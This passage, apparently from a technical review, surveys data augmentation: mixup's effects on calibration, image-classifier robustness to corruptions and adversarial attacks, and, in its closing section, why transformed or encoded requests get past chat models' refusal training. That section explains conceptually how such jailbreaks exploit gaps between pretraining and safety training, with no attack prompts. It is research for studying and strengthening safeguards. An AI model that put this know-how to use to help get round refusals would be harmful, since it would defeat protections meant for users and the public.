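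Mixup improved calibration a little when the strength of the blending, $\alpha$, was low, but worsened it when $\alpha$ was high. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.3% without mixup, 1.9% with $\alpha = 0.4$ and 10% with $\alpha = 1$. On CIFAR-100 it was 4.9% without mixup, 3.5% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 9.1% with $\alpha = 1$. Strong mixup made the network underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its confidence implied. Accuracy was about a percentage point higher with mixup at either strength.

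To find the cause of the calibration benefit, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend the single label of whichever image contributed more. The benefit disappeared, although the network still trained on a new picture at every step. It therefore seems to come from the soft labels, which split the target between two classes so that, as in the proofs, ever larger scores no longer reduce the loss.

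They also tried mixup on three small text-classification tasks. Blending two sentences word by word would produce nonsense, so they blended the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network. Calibration improved on all three tasks. The network was simple even for 2019, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that the effect isn't limited to images.

### Datasets where mixup hurts

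Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) reported nearly the opposite in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks from three families, and several of the networks were deeper than those in the 2019 experiments. For each dataset, they averaged the ECE over all the networks. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and the last two datasets are labelled by bird species and car model, respectively.

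| Dataset | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup | ECE with mixup and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41% | 4.35% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57% | 3.71% | 2.42% |
| SVHN | 1.90% | 5.00% | 2.17% |
| Birds | 2.39% | 14.22% | 4.95% |
| Cars | 2.06% | 18.13% | 2.84% |

Mixup helped only on CIFAR-100, where the networks were already badly miscalibrated. The networks for birds and cars had been pretrained on ImageNet and started with an ECE of about 2%. Mixup lowers confidence even when it is not too high, so it probably lowered it too far in these networks. The theorem has the same pattern when data are plentiful.

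Maroñas and colleagues object more generally that mixup forces confidence to change in a straight line between two examples without checking how often inputs along that line belong to each class. To correct this, they add a penalty to the loss for any gap between the network's average confidence and its accuracy on each batch of training images. This removed most of the damage to calibration, but on birds and cars the ECE was still higher than without mixup.

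They attributed the disagreement with the 2019 results to their deeper networks, but the blending strength, $\alpha$, is probably at least as important. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, found that the contradictory results appear when $\alpha$ varies. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 3.99% without mixup, 2.22% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 11.5% at $\alpha = 1$. For the same network on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 20.5%, 7.51% and 7.44%, and the lowest ECE was 3.92%, at $\alpha = 0.5$. No single strength suits every dataset, and the strength that gives the best accuracy is often too high for good calibration.

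### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually improves both accuracy and calibration. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that ensembles and mixup don't combine well. Many researchers had expected them to, because mixup had improved the calibration of single networks.

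This is partly because an ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. Suppose one network gives dog 0.9 and cat 0.1, and another gives dog 0.3 and cat 0.7. Their own confidences average 0.8, but the averaged prediction is dog with confidence 0.6. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members. Lower confidence and higher accuracy help when the networks are overconfident, but networks trained with mixup are often underconfident already, and averaging makes this worse.

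Wen and colleagues used a wide 28-layer network, $\alpha = 1$ and three kinds of ensemble. The table gives the ECE for two of them, one made of four networks that share most of their weights and one made of four that share none.

| Ensemble and dataset | No mixup | Mixup | Adjusted mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Shared weights, CIFAR-100 | 2.8% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
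| Separate networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.78% | 6.15% | 1.92% |
| Separate networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.1% | 9.42% | 5.22% |

The last column shows their proposed correction. After each pass through the training data, the program compares the network's confidence with its accuracy for every class on held-back images. It then applies mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, in more than 80% of the passes, and to cars and ships in less than 10%. With shared weights, the correction gave a lower ECE than no mixup and kept nearly all of mixup's accuracy gain. With separate networks, the correction was only partial, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

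Label smoothing, which moves a little of each label onto the wrong classes without blending any images, also harmed the calibration of ensembles. CutMix divides its labels too, so it probably carries the same risk. AugMix blends distorted copies of a single image and keeps the original label, and Wen and colleagues found that it didn't make ensembles underconfident. With four separate networks on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.59% with AugMix. On CIFAR-100, it was 5.1% with AugMix and 2.1% without, so keeping the label doesn't guarantee good calibration. Style augmentation also keeps the label, so it shouldn't penalize confident predictions the way soft labels do. But restyling changes a picture much more than AugMix does, so the AugMix results are only a rough guide to its effects.

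### After temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes little compute and can be applied after training, so Wang and colleagues argued that a fair comparison of mixup with ordinary training should be made after applying temperature scaling to both. They trained residual networks of four sizes on four datasets at three strengths of mixup, for a total of 48 comparisons. Mixup had the lower ECE in about 60% of them before scaling, but the higher ECE in about 82% after scaling.

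A model can have the lower ECE before temperature scaling and the higher ECE after it, because temperature scaling adjusts only one number. In an invented example, a two-class classifier gets 99% of easy inputs right and 70% of an equal number of hard inputs. Ordinary training might make every raw score twice as large as it should be, so the classifier gives confidence 0.9999 on the easy inputs and 0.845 on the hard ones. Its ECE is 7.7%, and dividing the scores by $T = 2$ removes all of it. Training with soft labels might instead give confidence 0.90 on the easy inputs and 0.75 on the hard ones. The ECE is then slightly lower, at 7.0%, but the classifier is underconfident on the easy inputs and overconfident on the hard ones. Raising the temperature worsens the underconfidence and lowering it worsens the overconfidence, so no temperature gets the ECE noticeably below 7.0%.

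Wang and colleagues split mixup into parts and traced the damage to the labels. The table shows results for the 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, with ECE measured after temperature scaling.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.79% |
| Full mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 96.0% | 0.91% |
| Mixing labels only | 94.2% | 1.64% |
| Mixing images only | 95.3% | 0.46% |

Mixing only the images, which Thulasidasan and colleagues had found useless for calibration, gives the best calibration here. The two findings are compatible because soft labels reduce overconfidence during training. A network trained without them therefore looks worse until temperature scaling is applied, which corrects overconfidence better than soft labels do. On average, mixing images alone beat ordinary training on three of the four datasets, while mixing labels alone did worse than ordinary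 training on all four. But mixing images alone loses much of mixup's gain in accuracy.

After scaling, full mixup at $\alpha = 1$ raised the ECE by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, averaged over the networks for each dataset. Before scaling, it could raise or lower the ECE by more than ten points. On CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.1$, mixup still gave a lower ECE after scaling for all four networks. So the objection undermines mixup as a calibration method, but a developer who uses mixup for its accuracy and applies temperature scaling afterwards loses little calibration.

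Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to keep the accuracy without the soft labels. They blend the same two images twice, in different proportions. If the network's output for a blend is roughly the same blend of its outputs for the two images, the two blends give two equations in two unknowns. The training program solves these for the output on each original image and trains that output on the image's undivided label. In their experiments, this gave higher average accuracy than ordinary training on all four datasets, with a similar or slightly lower ECE after scaling. When Bouniot and colleagues reran one version of the method on a 101-layer network, the ECE after scaling was higher than with ordinary training on two of three datasets.

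### Which images to blend

Mixup usually blends randomly chosen pairs of images. Bouniot and colleagues argued that the blend's label is more likely to be wrong when the two images are far apart, and they checked this on a network trained without mixup. They made 10,000 blends and found that the network assigned them to either of their source classes less often as the distance between the source images grew. Dissimilar images, such as a ship and a frog, may produce a blend that looks like some third class or like nothing in the data, while blending two similar dogs still produces something that looks like a dog.

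They then trained 34-layer networks with only the closer half or only the more distant half of the possible pairs. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 3.0% with close pairs and 4.6% with distant ones, and close pairs also did better at the four other cut-offs. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 3.4% and 4.3%, but the difference was within the variation between runs, and distant pairs did better at three of the four other cut-offs. Leaving pairs out also reduces variety, which can lower accuracy.

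Their own method therefore keeps every pair but adjusts the blending. Images that are close together in the network's internal representation get values of $\lambda$ nearer to 0.5 more often, while images that are far apart mostly get values near 0 or 1, so that one image dominates. With a 101-layer network, the ECE before and after temperature scaling was as follows.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | Distance-adjusted mixup |
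|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.30% → 0.58% | 2.20% → 1.47% | 2.20% → 0.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.33% → 1.82% | 5.77% → 2.58% | 2.23% → 1.11% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.03% → 1.62% | 5.49% → 1.93% | 3.04% → 1.06% |

The first two columns show the same pattern that Wang and colleagues reported, but a different group obtained these results with a different network. The last column suggests that soft labels need not harm calibration after scaling if they are correct more often.

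*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) takes the complaint about unnatural blends further. It argues that pixel blends and pasted collages, such as those CutMix makes, differ so much from real photographs that the confidence a network learns from them hardly carries over to real photographs. It proposes blends that combine the characteristics of two classes in one complete object. The criticism fits the results on dissimilar pairs, but it is too sweeping for mixup, which substantially reduces calibration error on some kinds of unfamiliar images.

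### Shifted images and transformers

Wang and colleagues ran their comparison on test images from the same collections as the training images, the setting where temperature scaling works best. Results on images that differ from the training data matter more for inputs that an attacker has altered.

Wen and colleagues also tested their ensembles on corrupted CIFAR pictures, with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. Mixup had raised the shared-weight ensemble's ECE from 2.8% to 9.7% on clean CIFAR-100 pictures, but it lowered the ECE from 19.1% to 8.8% on corrupted ones. Corruption reduces a network's accuracy more than its confidence, so a tendency towards underconfidence becomes an advantage. Part of the benefit probably comes from two errors cancelling, because a network that is underconfident on clean pictures and overconfident on badly damaged ones will look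 well calibrated at some level of damage in between. When Wen and colleagues added temperature scaling to their adjusted mixup, calibration improved on clean pictures but not on corrupted ones.

Bouniot and colleagues found similar gains for single networks and also tested a small vision transformer, which has the same general design as the networks behind chat models. They trained it on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions of the same kinds of object, and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. These figures are ECE without temperature scaling.

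| Network and test images | Ordinary training | Mixup | Distance-adjusted mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101-layer network, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 21.8% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| 101-layer network, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 17.7% | 9.9% |
| Transformer, ordinary ImageNet | 9.0% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Transformer, ImageNet-R | 35.9% | 29.3% | 28.6% |
| Transformer, ImageNet-A | 45.0% | 41.1% | 39.3% |

Mixup helped in every row, but much less with renditions than with corruption. On ImageNet-R, where the pictures differ in style, the transformer trained with mixup was right only 18% of the time. Nearly all of its calibration error must be overconfidence, so its average confidence was around 47%, far above its accuracy.

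Mixup can also make confidence more useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs, though in one experiment the gain was large only for random noise. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of STL-10 and measured how often a familiar picture got a higher confidence than an unfamiliar input, where guessing would give 50%. When the unfamiliar inputs were ImageNet pictures of other classes, the figure was 81% with ordinary training and 83% with mixup. When they were random noise, mixup raised it from 73% to 96%.

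### Inputs near the decision boundary

*Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) offers one explanation for why mixup can improve calibration. The researchers examined the last set of numbers a network computes before scoring the classes. Earlier work had found that ordinary training gathers each class's images around a single point there, with the points for different classes equally far apart. Fisher and colleagues trained a wide convolutional network and a vision transformer with mixup on three datasets. Blends of two images from one class still gathered at that class's point. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends near the middle. In networks trained without mixup, the region between the classes was noisy.

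In this arrangement, confidence and accuracy fall together. As a blend approaches half and half, the network becomes less confident. The blend also gets closer to the boundary, where a little random variation can put it on the wrong side, so mistakes become more common. Fisher and colleagues observed the channels in blended training images. They expect some test images to behave like noisy versions of these blends, so the explanation is plausible for ordinary photographs, but the evidence there is less direct.

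Even when measured correctly, calibration error describes averages, which can hide the inputs that an attacker wants. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.95 to 1,000 pictures. It gets all 900 of the clear cases right, but only half of the 100 that are close to the boundary. Its accuracy is therefore 95%, and the calibration error for the group is zero, but the classifier is underconfident on the clear cases and badly overconfident on the doubtful ones. Maroñas and colleagues describe a similar failure in their own correction, which matches average confidence to accuracy. On a batch with 90% accuracy, a network can satisfy it by giving half the pictures confidence 0.8 and the other half 1.0.

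Negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than ECE does. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is 0.69 for an even guess between two classes and 4.6 when the right answer gets only 1%. As Maroñas and colleagues point out, a single mistake made with complete confidence makes it infinite, while barely changing ECE. It would expose the 100 doubtful pictures better than ECE does, although it is still an average over whatever inputs the evaluator collected.

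Confidence also doesn't measure how much an input must change before the predicted class switches. Temperature scaling, for example, adjusts confidence without affecting how large that change must be. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested images moved away from the training data in random directions. With mixup, confidence declined gradually along with accuracy, while the ordinary network first lost confidence and then regained it as the images became unrecognisable. But random noise rarely follows the shortest path across a decision boundary, and they left testing on inputs altered by an attacker to future work.

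## Robustness experiments on image classifiers

Training a classifier on altered images usually makes it better at recognising images altered in the same way. How far this improvement extends to other alterations matters more for safety. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups tested this by training image classifiers on one set of alterations and testing them on another. Like the calibration experiments, these mostly used small convolutional networks. Some of the explanations now look doubtful, but newer work has found much the same pattern of gains.

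### Texture and shape

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and the texture of its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two the classifier used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to separate them. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant and clock, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks tested had classified every source picture correctly, so the answer to a combined picture should depend on which cue the network relied on more.

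If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

and answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that several of the later experiments also used, had 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks can classify ImageNet pictures without using shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the class. The small-patch network reached only 10% on it. ResNet-50 learned the new data set well, and its shape bias rose to 81%. The training pictures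 and the cue-conflict pictures came from different style-transfer algorithms, so the network hadn't just learned one algorithm's quirks.

The training also helped against kinds of damage it didn't include. ImageNet-C is a standard test that applies much the same 15 corruptions to ImageNet pictures as were used on the corrupted CIFAR pictures. Training on ordinary and stylised pictures together lowered ResNet-50's error score on it from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. But in a separate test, a network trained only on stylised pictures coped worse with blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail, which may have taught the network to rely on sharp edges.

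*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reported a similar shift towards shape without painting styles, using much simpler changes. It also found that random cropping, a standard augmentation, was partly responsible for the texture bias. A random crop can be as small as 8% of the picture, so it may show fur but no outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above it.

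| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
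| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five percentage points. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and the networks learned to classify them by shape at least as easily as by texture. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mainly from the training data, including the augmentations.

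### Doubts about the texture test

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the cue-conflict test itself, pointing out that shape bias is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A rising score may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at textures. This objection has less force against Hermann and colleagues, who reported both parts of the ratio and found that the share of answers matching the shape more than tripled.

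Kim and colleagues also found that many of the combined pictures are hard for both people and networks to recognise. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background of the pictures substantially raised the shape scores of 86 networks, by about as much as stylised training had raised scores on the original pictures.

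In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into nine tiles and shuffled them. It kept only 28% with 36 smaller tiles, which destroy local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape. Their measurements weaken the comparison, because the filter left about half of the texture while the 36-tile shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would also have lost more accuracy from the shuffle.

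These criticisms don't affect the finding of lower error on ImageNet-C, which doesn't depend on how shape bias is measured. The explanation for it is less certain. Geirhos and colleagues believed that shape was a generally reliable cue and that learning to use it made the network robust "in a very general way". If stylised training worked some other way, there is less reason to expect the gain to extend to every kind of image damage.

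### Noise, fog and frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed that an augmentation can make a classifier more robust to some kinds of image damage but less robust to others. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. The first added random noise to the training pictures. The second, adversarial training, searched for a small change to each picture that made the network fail, then trained the network on the changed picture. The third, AutoAugment, used a varied mixture of image transformations that an automated search had selected for accuracy on undamaged pictures. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures.

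| Test pictures | Ordinary | Noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast change | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by six points but lowered accuracy on fog by 18 points and on contrast changes by 25, so the higher average did not mean the network was more robust to every type of image corruption.

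Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by frequency. Mathematically, a picture is a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves are broad, like the change from a bright sky to a dark field, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Let $X$ be a picture, $C(X)$ its corrupted version and $H$ a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The high-frequency share of the damage is then

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

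This share is relatively high for noise and low for fog and contrast. Training with noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to ignore it and depends more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Adversarial training has a similar effect.

Several tests support this account. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two under noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, but did far worse under high-frequency noise. Yin and colleagues also filtered fine detail out of the pictures given to an ordinary network. Although this network had no noise in its training, the filter raised its accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 88% and lowered it on fog from 90% to 82%, roughly the same trade-off.

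The small changes that an attack found against the ordinary network were spread fairly evenly across the frequencies. After adversarial training, the successful changes lay more in the low frequencies, which the network had come to rely on. Defences that only remove fine detail, such as compressing the picture before classifying it, are therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who can search the other frequencies.

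Yin and colleagues tried to make a network robust to fog by training it on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They attribute the drop to natural pictures holding most of their information in the low frequencies, which a network can't learn to ignore as easily as fine detail. The random noise also lacks the structure of fog, so matching one statistic of a transformation doesn't make training examples a good substitute for it.

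In another experiment, they trained on all the corruptions but one and tested on the one left out. This worked better than ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions they could test. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, and on Gaussian blur from 73% to 94%. Both resemble corruptions that were still in the training set, such as speckle noise and defocus blur. Accuracy on fog rose by less than a point, and accuracy on brightness fell by about one. Accuracy on those two was already high, which left less room for improvement, but the results suggest that a held-out corruption can be much easier when something similar stays in training.

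### Measuring the distance

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) measures how similar training augmentations are to test corruptions. It reports that networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of pictures did well on motion blur, although blur was not among the augmentations. Overlaid, shifted copies look much like a blurred picture. Excluding a test corruption from the training augmentations by name therefore doesn't guarantee that the network hasn't trained on something similar.

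Their measure starts with an ordinary trained network and uses the numbers in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, to describe a picture. They describe a transformation $t$ by how far it moves these numbers on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

An augmentation scheme can produce many different transformations. The minimal sample distance takes a large sample $A$ of them and finds the one nearest to the average effect of the corruption:

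$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

In an invented example with two features, suppose a corruption moves pictures by $(3, 1)$ on average. A scheme produces three transformations, with effects $(0, 0)$, $(1, 5)$ and $(3, 2)$. Their distances from the corruption are 3.2, 4.5 and 1, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three effects is 2.1 from the corruption, so a measure based on averages would not show how close the third transformation is.

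Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum distance because networks can learn from rare examples. They trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and tested on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained the noise, even though the distance between averages grew steadily as the noise became rarer.

They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with augmentations closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary pictures that the features don't represent it well.

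If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that a network with default training had about the same error on both sets. The table shows the error of ResNet-50 with several augmentations and each one's improvement over default training, in percentage points.

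| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

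Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of a picture, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by altering the internals of a network that processes them. AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage on the new corruptions, while AugMix, which uses a wider range of changes, kept more than half. Some gains turned into losses, as when Patch Gaussian raised the error on one of the new CIFAR-10 corruptions from 42.9% to 59.5%.

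The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Five other networks, whose robustness came mainly from their design or from more training data, showed no consistent drop. The distance measure explains Stylized-ImageNet less well, because Stylized-ImageNet looks unlike any of the corruptions but still lost two-thirds of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that Stylized-ImageNet helps mostly with high-frequency damage, and the new set contains less of it.

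They recommend splitting transformations, like data, into sets for training, for choosing between methods and for a final test. The usual sets of transformations are tiny by that standard. ImageNet-C has only 15 corruptions, and several augmentation schemes combine about ten basic changes.

### Augmentation combined with adversarial training

Random corruptions don't look for a classifier's weak points, but attackers do. Adversarial training prepares for this by choosing the model settings $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst small change:

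$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may move. In the CIFAR-10 experiments below, that is 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under such an attack. (Mixup has a proven bound against small attacks, but only an approximate one, and only for certain simple models.)

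At first, ordinary augmentation added almost nothing to adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. In one CIFAR-10 run it fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Cutout, which blanks out patches of an image, and mixup both slowed the decline, but neither beat stopping early. With a smaller 18-layer network, stopping at the peak gave 53.1%, while training to the end gave 51.2% with cutout and 50.9% with mixup.

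A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a clear gain by adding weight averaging. The training program keeps a second set of model settings, $\theta'$, and moves it slightly towards the current settings after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta,$$

with $\tau$ just below 1. The averaged settings are the ones used for testing. The following results are for CIFAR-10, with averaging in both columns.

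| Network | Robust accuracy, random crops | Robust accuracy, CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| 28-layer wide ResNet | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| 70-layer wide ResNet | 57.1% | 60.1% |

The last figure was a record for training without extra images. CutMix also raised accuracy on undamaged images by about two points on the two wide networks, but lowered it on the smallest network.

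Averaging the weights of a network's successive versions works well when the versions are equally good but make different mistakes, because it has much the same effect as letting them vote. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training instead of falling. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one run on 10,000 test images under attack, and each version misclassified an average of 888 images that the other two got right. With random crops, the later versions get worse, so including them in the average eventually reduces robustness.

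Mixup gained only 0.9 points on the 28-layer network. It worked best with weak blending, whereas CutMix worked best with large patches. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys small details the network needs under attack, while a pasted patch leaves them intact. So an augmentation's value depends on the rest of the training, and the failures of 2020 did not show that augmentation could never help.

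Even the best of these networks misclassified about two in five test pictures under attack. The attacks were strong and adapted to the network, but they could change pictures only within the same small limit used in training. The test therefore gives little evidence about larger changes, such as fog. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training made foggy pictures harder for networks to classify.

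### How the results stand in 2025 and 2026

Augmentation is still one of the main ways to make image classifiers robust, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls it a dominant direction for corruption robustness, though the methods have changed. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained on both real and generated images and applied style transfer to some of each. They reached 93.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Restyling the generated images helped more than restyling the real ones, even though it made them less realistic by the usual measure. They attribute this to style transfer replacing the generator's flawed textures while keeping its good object shapes.

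Training on generated images has also surpassed the 2021 CutMix result. Siedel and colleagues report that all the top entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for resisting attacks that make small changes to an image use generated data. Generated data gives a network more variety within a familiar task, but these results don't show how the network handles an unfamiliar transformation.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures performance on unseen damage for networks trained on pictures from across the web, because the web already contains many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be very rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. In a comparison of image features, the new test was further from web data than ImageNet-C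 was, although this can't prove that the training data contained no similar pictures.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. Broad training therefore seems to make models somewhat robust to changes they weren't deliberately trained on. But a large vision transformer averaged only 57% on the six distortions, and further training on those exact distortions raised this to 88%. On stickers, its accuracy rose from 25% to 67%. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures was above 99% both before and after the further training, so a test on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the weakness.

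### What to expect from a chosen list

A developer who trains any system on a chosen list of transformations can expect the largest gains on that list and on changes that affect the system in a similar way. The names of transformations are a poor guide to which changes have similar effects, as the results for shifted pictures and motion blur show. If the list contains only closely related transformations, holding one out for testing makes the test easy, and a good result may not carry over to other changes.

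Variety is likely to help more than extra examples of the same few changes. In the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur, a very small share of relevant examples was enough. AutoAugment and AugMix, which combine many kinds of change, also kept more of their gains on unfamiliar corruptions than Patch Gaussian did. A longer and more varied list of changes is more likely to include something close to a new one, though it can't include every possible change.

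Training on the listed transformations may make some failures worse, so the developer needs to compare the system with an otherwise identical one trained without them, separately for each transformation. Suppose a system fails on 5% of inputs under each of nine familiar transformations and on 40% under one unfamiliar transformation. Its average failure rate is 8.5%, but an attacker who finds that transformation succeeds 40% of the time.

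These experiments are a better guide to the pattern of augmentation's effects in chat models than to the size of those effects. An image classifier can still recognise a cat when the picture loses fine detail, but changing one word of a request can change its meaning. Large language models are also trained on far more varied data before safety training, which could make the gains spread further. Measuring how far the gains spread in refusal training requires tests on the chat models themselves.

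## Why transformed requests get past refusal training

When a chat model gives a harmful answer to a rewritten request, it must have understood the request well enough to answer it, yet it didn't refuse. One explanation is that the model understands many more kinds of input than its refusal training covered. This explanation has the most direct evidence from chat models. A second is that training lowers the average failure rate, while an attacker needs only one failure. A third comes from attacks on image classifiers, in which the attackers use augmentation themselves.

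### Understanding without refusing

*Jailbroken* (2023) was an early paper to describe the mismatch between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, uses more data and more varied data than safety training does. The model therefore picks up abilities that safety training never covered, such as following encoded instructions. When a harmful request depends on one of those abilities, the model may answer it "without safety considerations".

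On this account, a transformation helps an attacker only if the resulting request is strange enough to escape refusal but familiar enough for the model to understand. If the request is badly garbled, the model can't understand it. This may be why some of the larger systems in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

The account also depends on what the safety data contained. *Jailbroken* says the safety data for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 probably included no encoded instructions, but only the companies could have confirmed this. Later researchers have looked for the mismatch inside models whose training they could examine.

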